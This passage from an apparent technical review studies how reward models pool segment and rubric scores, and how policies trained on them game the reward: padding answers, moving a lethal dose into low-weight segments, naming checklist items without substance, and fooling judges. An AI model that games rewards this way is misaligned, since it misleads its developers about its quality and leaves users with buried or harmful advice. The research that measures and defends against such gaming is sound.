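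This choice satisfies the standard assumption exactly but creates a shortcut. Each prefix contains all the earlier ones, so once one is wrong, all later ones are too. The last prefix therefore always has the same label as the whole solution, and a model can fit every training label by judging only that prefix.

With maximum pooling, the scorer's ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed. By the end of training, it was judging whole solutions rather than individual steps. It gave the early prefixes of wrong solutions an error probability near zero, and the probability jumped only at the last step. This may be because the maximum passes gradient only to the highest-scoring prefix. That tends to be the last one, which holds the most evidence, so early prefixes get no gradient to raise their scores.

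LCA replaces the maximum with the softmax-weighted mean from the first section. For prefixes with error probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the output score is y = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where each weight wᵢ is proportional to e^(pᵢ/α) and α is the temperature. Every prefix gets some correction, and those with higher error probabilities get more. Since the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one prefix's weight can be at most e^(1/α) times another's, which is 2.7 times at α = 1 and 148 times at α = 0.2. At α = 1, the formula is the exponential softmax that Wang, Li and Metze tested.

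A high temperature makes training change scores that are already correct. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong only at the last step, and a perfect scorer gives the first nine prefixes 0 and the last one 1. At α = 1, the output score is only 0.23, even though the solution is wrong, so training also raises the scores of the nine correct prefixes. At α = 0.2, the output score is 0.94 and little correction remains. But a very low temperature concentrates the correction on one prefix, as the maximum does, so other wrong prefixes get almost none.

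During training, the team also treats the weights as constants, so that the gradient for prefix *i* is simply wᵢ. The full gradient would be

(wᵢ / α) × (α + pᵢ − y)

At α = 0.2, a prefix scored 0.3 in a wrong solution scored 0.7 has a full gradient of −wᵢ, so training would lower its score even if it contains the error. An early wrong guess about where the error is could reinforce itself this way. Treating the weights as constants raised the average error-finding score from 62.5 to 64.3. *Provable Multi-instance Deep AUC Maximization with Stochastic Pooling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a smoothed maximum, α × log of the mean of e^(pᵢ/α), that has the same ∂y/∂pᵢ as the constant-weight method but gives different output scores.

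Wang, Li and Metze liked the linear softmax because it lowers the low scores. Lowering them helps when the model's first guesses are roughly right and hurts otherwise. Jia and colleagues didn't test the linear softmax, so it isn't clear whether the benefit or the harm would be larger for reasoning steps.

#### The consistency theorem

Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, only the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss. They also prove that any sequence of scorers whose loss approaches that minimum approaches the correct labels. Both results assume a fixed maximum bag size and a fixed number M such that no group of negative instances appears in positive bags more than M times as often as in negative bags. This rules out harmless instances that occur only in bad outputs.

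The assumption is mild but necessary. If the harmless phrase "for educational purposes only" appeared only in harmful answers, whole-output labels could not show that the phrase itself was harmless, no matter how many labels there were.

The theorem describes the loss over the whole distribution of outputs, and the paper notes that it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum. The theorem also allows any score for segments that never occur in that distribution. This matters little for grading more solutions of the same kind, but a policy in training can start to produce such segments.

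#### How well LCA locates errors

The main test used ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which human annotators marked the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in wrong solutions and one for accepting correct solutions. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, LCA averaged 37.6, and the next-best method without human step labels averaged 30.9. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LCA averaged 40.2 and the next best, PQM, 38.1. PQM needs extra sampling to estimate where each error lies, which LCA avoids. The results for the Qwen model were:

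| Problem set | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted | LCA's F1 | PQM's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 51.2% | 91.7% | 65.7 | 55.7 |
| MATH (competition) | 33.4% | 90.6% | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 86.1% | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 11.3% | 84.6% | 19.9 | 24.5 |

LCA's lead comes from the easier problems, and on the hardest set it located only about one error in nine. The team chose α = 1 based on that setting's score on the MATH set, and without MATH the lead over PQM shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. The lead with the Llama model is more convincing, at about 6 points without MATH.

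In best-of-N selection, LCA averaged 55.2% correct answers against 54.2% for the next-best method, so better error location barely improved the choice of solutions.

To compare pooling functions, Jia and colleagues used cleaner labels. They took solutions with human step labels, marked a solution as wrong if any step was wrong, and discarded the step labels. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the softmax-weighted mean at α = 0.2 beat the plain mean, attention and conjunctive pooling, and nearly matched a scorer trained on the step labels. Its average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0 when the team replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled as correct. On questions from 14 fields, including law and health, LCA reached 46.0 and the scorer trained on step labels reached 49.5.

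The best temperature was 1.0 in the main experiments, 0.2 with the cleaner labels and 0.03 on the mixed questions. Higher temperatures helped on hard problems, where solutions contain many errors, and hurt on easy ones. Developers can't find the best temperature from whole-output labels, according to the paper, so they still need a small set of step labels to choose it.

Jia and colleagues list further limits. A correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning, which violates the standard assumption. The solutions they studied rarely exceeded a few dozen steps, and they don't know whether the method works with hundreds or thousands. They also left training a policy on the scores as an open problem because of the risk of reward hacking.

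### What learned weights teach a policy

If a developer trains a policy on a reward with learned weights, improving a segment raises the reward by the segment's improvement times its weight, so the policy has most to gain where the weights are high. This is useful as long as the weights match the importance of the segments. But the weights reflect which segments predicted the label in past outputs.

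Answer B shows what can go wrong. Assume that past harms mostly occurred in the dosage paragraph, so this paragraph has a weight of 0.30 and the other nine segments share the remaining 0.70 equally. The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic holds for any weighted mean of quality scores:

| Version of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer A, all segments at 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Answer B, harmful segment is the dosage paragraph | 0.63 |
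| Answer B, same harm moved to another segment | 0.83 |
| Answer B, harm repaired to 0.9 | 0.90 |

Moving the lethal dose to a closing remark raises the score nearly three quarters as much as correcting it would, and puts B ahead of A. The policy can learn to do this without planning it, because if some sampled answers happen to mention the dose elsewhere, they score higher and training makes them more likely.

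Attention weights also depend on the text, which the policy writes. They sum to 1, so more weight on one segment means less on the others. Adding one good segment with as much weight as the existing ten combined would halve the dosage paragraph's weight and raise B from 0.63 to 0.77. Under a plain mean, it would take ten new segments to halve a segment's weight.

The softmax-weighted mean is safer in this respect because the scores determine its weights. A segment that the scorer rates as harmful gets a high weight wherever it appears in the output. The policy can still gain reward by producing harmful text that the scorer doesn't rate as harmful, and padding still dilutes a harmful segment's weight when the temperature is high.

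Rare harms are also hard to learn, whatever the choice of weights, because few labeled outputs contain them. If one output in a thousand contains a certain harm, 100,000 labeled outputs provide 100 examples. In Gildenblat and colleagues' digit test, half of the bags were positive, so 100 examples correspond to 200 bags, about the point where certainty pooling began to work and attention pooling still did worse. That task was to spot a handwritten 9 among other digits. A dangerous dose can take many more forms than a 9, so 100 examples are probably too few for a model to learn to score it reliably or give it much weight.

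These claims are all derived from the formulas. The closest measurement comes from Kramár and colleagues, who moved from short prompts to long ones, a change that no policy caused. Their probe with learned weights missed most of the harmful long prompts. A probe trained the same way but used with a maximum missed none, though it raised many false alarms. So the token scores still contained the signal, but the weighted average lost it.

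Research on agents in simulated worlds has come closer to testing a policy. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats an agent's run as a bag and each step as an instance, with the run's total reward as the only label. The model adds up step rewards without weights, but a memory carries information from earlier steps, so the same action can have a different value later. In one task, reaching a treasure earns nothing unless the agent has already collected a key.

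Agents trained on these learned rewards matched, and sometimes outperformed, agents with access to the true ones. This is evidence that whole-run labels can yield step rewards good enough to train on. But the conditions were favorable, because the labels came from a formula instead of from people, and the tasks were four two-dimensional navigation games and a lunar lander, which offer far fewer ways to exploit a reward than written language does. The experiments also didn't use learned weights, so they couldn't show whether a policy would move its failures to where the weights are low.

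*Preference Transformer* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) does learn weights. People compare two clips of a robot or simulated agent, and the model predicts their choice from a weighted sum of step rewards, which *PEARL* (2023), another paper on robot learning, writes as

P(first clip preferred) = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)), with S = w₁r₁ + … + w_H r_H

for clips of H steps. The paper reports better results than earlier preference models on navigation, movement and robotic manipulation, and finds that the weights pick out the events that decided people's choices. It leaves the use of those weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

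Leaving the weights out of the reward also carries a risk, because only the product of weight and reward affects the prediction in the formula. A step with a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 5 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5. If the policy is then trained on the step rewards alone, it receives ten times as much reward for the first step, although nothing in the human choices supports the difference. Such scores can arise in practice, as with the false bus sounds, where the network gave high scores but low weights. None of these studies measured whether a policy would exploit them.

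A developer can reduce these risks by labeling the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. Jia and colleagues suggest that LCA suits this because it needs only whole-output labels, which are easy to get when a program checks the answer. Labels for harm usually depend on a person reading the whole output. Early and colleagues point out that people's overall judgments may follow the peak-end rule, in which the most intense moment and the ending count more than the rest. Weights fitted to such labels would be low in the uneventful middle of an output. If the policy's failures moved there, the same readers would probably overlook them when labeling the new outputs too.

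## Groups, gates and required criteria: limiting what can be traded off

The best experiments on compensation come from checklist, or rubric, rewards, because researchers have trained policies on the same criteria combined in different ways. Unlike segments, criteria are fixed in number, so a policy can't dilute a failed criterion by writing more. But it can still raise its reward by adding text that meets other criteria, even if the additions make the one sentence the user needed harder to find.

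### A fixed price for every criterion

The usual reward is a weighted sum. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, then

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this form. Some rubrics also give negative weights to behavior that an answer should avoid.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion *i*. Raising pᵢ by some amount raises the expected reward by that amount times the criterion's share of the total weight. This gain doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on whether the answer meets the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct triage decision, which settles how urgently a patient needs care, with a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights, both add the same reward, though triage takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes almost none. On a list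 of thirty equal criteria, a policy that gets triage wrong loses one thirtieth of the maximum reward and more than makes up for that by adding two easy reminders.

### Medical answers after additive training

The study used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 steps on medical questions from RubricHub. RubricHub is a collection of prompts with rubrics, each typically containing 20 to 30 criteria. The team then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and reported two scores. Coverage uses the criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness uses separate consensus criteria that the team held out from training. These test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

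Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which warns against burying the referral in verbose text. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness on 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A developer who tracked only coverage, the score that published work usually reports, would have seen steady improvement.

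A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave both scores. Its agreement with physicians was close to the average physician's (0.62 against 0.65), but lower on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Two models also compared answers without any criteria, and chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs with a decision. The held-out criteria alone therefore don't explain the decline, though its size is less certain.

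### The same criteria, combined differently

The team next kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a reward. A language model sorted each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. An answer earns a group's combined weight if it satisfies every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise.

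Grouping changes the price of each criterion. Suppose four of twelve equal criteria form a group, and the policy meets three of them 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. Under the sum, each criterion pays 1/12, or 0.083, per unit of probability. In the group, if the criteria are independent, the prices are

- hard criterion: 4/12 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.243
- each easy criterion: 4/12 × 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.054

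Meeting the hard criterion now adds three times as much reward as before, and meeting each easy one adds a third less. But if the policy met the other three only 30% of the time, meeting the hard criterion would add just 0.009, so a policy far from completing a group gets little reward for early progress.

The team's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. Another version has the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for these rewards and several controls, some of which add GRPO's drift penalty. Most figures are averages over three training runs.

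| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
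| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, weak drift penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, weak drift penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, strong drift penalty | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

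Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third, and coverage rose slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for one overall score. The wording, prompts and training algorithm stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the combining rule causes part of the damage. But without a drift penalty, every rule recovered less than half of the smaller model's lost points.

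The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Making answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness by only about one point. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing formatting and duplicate items didn't help. Only 13.5% of criteria counted as critical, so if all weights had started equal, the critical ones would still have held less than 40% of the positive weight after tripling. A criterion's nominal weight also doesn't determine its effective weight, as the examples from test theory showed.

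A strong drift penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed two thirds of the gain in coverage. A weak penalty barely helped when used with the sum, but with ProRubric it gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and kept coverage 3.9 points above the untrained model's. That combination is arguably the best compromise among these rewards.

Other results suggest that a strict "and" isn't necessarily best. Giving each group one of four grades worked as well as pass or fail, and so did a single overall score, which has no "and" at all. None of these versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. A single all-or-nothing group did not harm appropriateness, but the answers tied in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, so GRPO learned nothing from those groups. This may explain the lower coverage.

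ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. In one training example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, divided into emergency recognition (59), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that never recommends urgent care but satisfies the other three groups would earn 174/233, or about 75% of the maximum.

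Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers included with RubricHub scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than any of these rewards, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The prompts and rubrics alone therefore don't cause the collapse. However, fine-tuning lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam without a rubric, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

### Differences between subjects

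The team also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare subjects, it scored appropriateness with four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unnecessary material. The last two columns show how the weighted sum (0 to 100) changed when the team edited the untrained model's answers.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming a checklist item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
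|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine fell furthest. Medical answers could gain reward by naming an item without discussing it. Naming an item earned no reward in science, where the criteria require substantive work such as deriving a threshold energy. Science policies still gained reward by adding material that nobody had requested.

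In dialogue, grouping the unchanged criteria was enough to recover the loss. In science, grouping them or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average, so rewriting the criteria mattered there. It is also less clear that science answers got worse, because of the two judges that saw no criteria, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and the other in 90%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighted completeness differently.

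Writing improved even though unrequested material earned almost as much as in medicine. The study leaves this unexplained.

### Failures that the rubric never mentions

Another possible explanation is that rubrics leave out important ways to fail. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, also with RubricHub rubrics. They separated the training judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

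A panel of three stronger models checked for judge mistakes among the criteria that the policy had just started to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with it, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

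Mahmoud and colleagues point to how the rubric weight was distributed. About 90% of it rewarded content that should be present, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. Training raised the satisfaction rate for "presence" criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for "absence" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A designer can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

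This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. The instructions for judging without a rubric also told the models to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, which favors the untrained model if longer answers contain more errors. The grouping experiment is stronger causal evidence because it changed the combining rule and kept the same criteria.

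The strongest support for Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation comes from a further test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The team added one criterion to every checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Its weight was equal to that of an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness changed as follows:

| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
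| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion recovered 8.2 points under the sum, almost as much as grouping the original criteria. Using it with ProRubric recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points, close to the 19.0 their separate gains add up to. The two explanations therefore seem to describe largely separate causes. The comparison somewhat favors the added criterion, because that criterion covers nearly the same thing the held-out physician criteria test.

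Judge mistakes also affect how strict a group is in practice. In the grouped rewards, the judge reads all the requirements and returns a single verdict, so no program checks that each one passed. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted their training judges' mistakes, the most common, at 33%, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts, even though the judges' instructions said that every part had to hold. To enforce a strict "and", a designer can ask for a separate verdict on each requirement and multiply the verdicts in code, but then a single false rejection sets the whole group's score to zero.

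### Essential criteria that can cancel the reward

A gate is a condition that sets the reward to zero if an output fails it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use gates to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it becomes zero if

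- any essential criterion scores below 0.5,
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1, or
- the answer breaks a format rule, for example by repeating itself or mixing languages.

Additional criteria can therefore raise an answer's reward only if the answer passes the gate. In the car accident example, if urgent care were essential, an answer that omitted it would receive zero reward instead of 75% of the maximum.

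Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores within a group of sampled answers. Without this step, an answer with one reading mistake and another with ten can barely differ in score, with both above 0.9. But stretching makes the gate depend on the other answers in the group. Suppose the threshold in the stretching formula is 0.5, and one answer scores 0.95 on two essential criteria while the rest of its group scores 1.0 on both. The formula lowers both of its scores to 0.5, so the answer counts as partly meeting two essential criteria and earns nothing. In a group of weaker answers, the same answer could receive full credit.

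On 15 image benchmarks, the method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with three sets of training data. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. These gains don't show how much the gate contributed, because the method also changes what the judge checks and how it scores. The team also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the averages for both methods.

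Gates also make it more likely that every answer in a group earns zero. Yu and colleagues trained only on questions where at least one of eight attempts got no credit on an essential criterion. This filter removes questions on which every attempt succeeds, but not those on which every attempt fails.

### Prerequisites between criteria

Sometimes a criterion matters only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn much credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEAR, which represents these dependencies as a graph. A language model draws the graph once for each rubric, before training, with arrows from "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them.

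GEAR then adjusts the judge's scores, starting with criteria that have no parents. If pᵢ is the judge's score for a child, its adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × [q_j + (1 − q_j) × λ], with one such bracket for each parent *j*

The retention factor λ is the share of its credit the child keeps if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether the child applies at all. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

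Suppose the judge scores use of evidence at 0.9 and factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite for it, at 0.3. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40. With equal weights, improving accuracy raises the total score 1.72 times as much as it would under a plain sum, because it also restores credit for the evidence. Improving the use of evidence raises the total only 0.44 times as much as it would under a plain sum.

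The experiments compared this rule with a plain sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all of a child's credit when a parent fails. The scores below average benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, over three training runs:

| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating did worst because judges make mistakes, and when a judge wrongly fails a parent criterion, its children lose the credit they earned. In human-labeled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the legitimate credit and GEAR kept 65%.

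The graph's structure also mattered. On the medical benchmark, the real graph gave 62.9, the plain sum 56.7, and a graph with randomly redrawn arrows 55.8. Writing the prerequisites into the criteria and then using a plain sum achieved a little over half of GEAR's average gain, so stating the prerequisites accounts for much of the benefit.

These benchmarks also use rubrics, so their scores are closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness. In the medical study, coverage scores rose while answers got worse. Human raters preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties. This is reassuring, but the raters judged how well answers fitted the rubric and didn't do an expert check of the facts.

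Hard gating did worse than a plain sum in GEAR, but grouping criteria under an "and" did better in the medical study. A possible reason, which neither study tested, is that GEAR's hard gates applied the rule mechanically to separate verdicts, while the medical judge gave one verdict per group and may have overlooked small gaps.

### Safety limits for each output

Compensation can also happen between outputs. A common way to train for safety uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called cost. Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average cost at or below a limit *d*:

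maximize E[helpfulness] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that when a safety limit applies to the average cost, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Suppose a cost above 0 means an answer is unsafe, and a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe.

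Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. The same two answers now average 2.5 and violate the limit. The training objective becomes

helpfulness − λ × max(cost, 0)

Here λ is a penalty that grows while the policy produces unsafe answers, up to a fixed maximum. RePO gives no credit for being safer than necessary, much as Clip gives none for good steps.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
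|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On the Llama model, Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero, but 23% of its answers were still unsafe. RePO cut that share to under 9% and also scored higher on helpfulness. GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe (last column), but it judged a mostly different set of prompts, so the two safety columns aren't directly comparable. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so its figures probably overstate the safety of both methods.

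RePO can still produce unsafe answers because λ has a maximum, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a harm. With λ at 2, a harm score of 0.5 lowers the objective by 1, so an unsafe answer with that score still rates higher than a safe one if it is more than 1 point more helpful.

A limit per output also does not prevent compensation within an output. If the cost model scores answer B as a whole, nine good segments can offset the lethal one in the score passed to RePO. The designer would also need a strict rule within each output, such as setting its cost to the highest harm score of any segment.

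### Testing a reward by editing answers

A developer can look for such weaknesses before training. The team behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
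| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases serve as a control, since a change that keeps the meaning shouldn't affect the reward. They moved every reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, dropping the key advice and naming one checklist item would together gain about 6.4 points, if the effects are additive. Under ProRubric, the same two edits cancel out, so a policy would still lose nothing by replacing its most important advice with a term from the checklist.

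Scores under strict rules may change so little when advice is missing because the untrained answers already failed many groups and had no credit left to lose in them. The test should therefore include answers that pass, where removing the advice can lose all the credit for a group.

The same method can check a single criterion. The judge failed 54% of unedited answers on the added appropriateness criterion, and 57% after the team deleted the key sentence. Adding checklist terms raised the failure rate to 82%. The criterion therefore penalized extra material but barely penalized missing advice.

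Useful edits for rewards that combine segment scores are planting a known harm, padding the answer and moving the segment boundaries. The next table starts with a harmless version of answer B and then adds the lethal dose. The last column uses a gate that sets the mean to zero if any segment scores below 0.3. As in the earlier examples, a merged segment gets the average of its parts.

| Version | Mean | Minimum | Mean with gate |
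|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, all segments at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmless version of B, all at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harm planted in one segment (answer B) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| B with ten more segments at 0.9 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| B with each good segment cut in two | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| B with the harmful segment merged into a good one | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

A rule passes if the planted harm puts B below A and no later edit raises B back above A without removing the harm. The mean fails immediately. The minimum passes, as does the mean of the worst two segments, which rises only from 0.45 to 0.675 after the merge. The gate still works after padding and splitting, but merging raises the harmful segment's score to 0.45, just enough to clear the gate, and the reward jumps from 0 to 0.85. Raising the gate to 0.5 would stop this merge, but not one that combines the harmful segment with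 two good ones, which averages 0.6.

A real judge may not average within a segment, so a developer needs to run the judge on the edited text instead of relying on this arithmetic. Planting the harm in different places and wording it differently also shows whether the judge misses some versions. Small changes in reward matter too, because GRPO can magnify them.

Yu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 bad answers written by language models. Some had no final answer, some were irrelevant, some were plausible but wrong, and some were designed to win undeserved credit. The judge works with a program that checks extracted values, such as numbers, against the correct ones. Without this program, the judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary answers, at 95.3% instead of 95.0%, so it would have looked better in a test that used only those. But it was easier to fool. It wrongly gave credit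 to 21.2% of the answers designed to win it, up from 18.0%, and to 15.1% of those without a final answer, up from 11.5%.

Edits can reveal only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test, and they don't predict what training will do. In the writing experiments, adding unrequested material raised the reward substantially, yet the trained policy's answers became more appropriate. Repeating the edits on the policy's own answers during training would show whether they still raise the reward and whether new phrasings have begun to raise it too.
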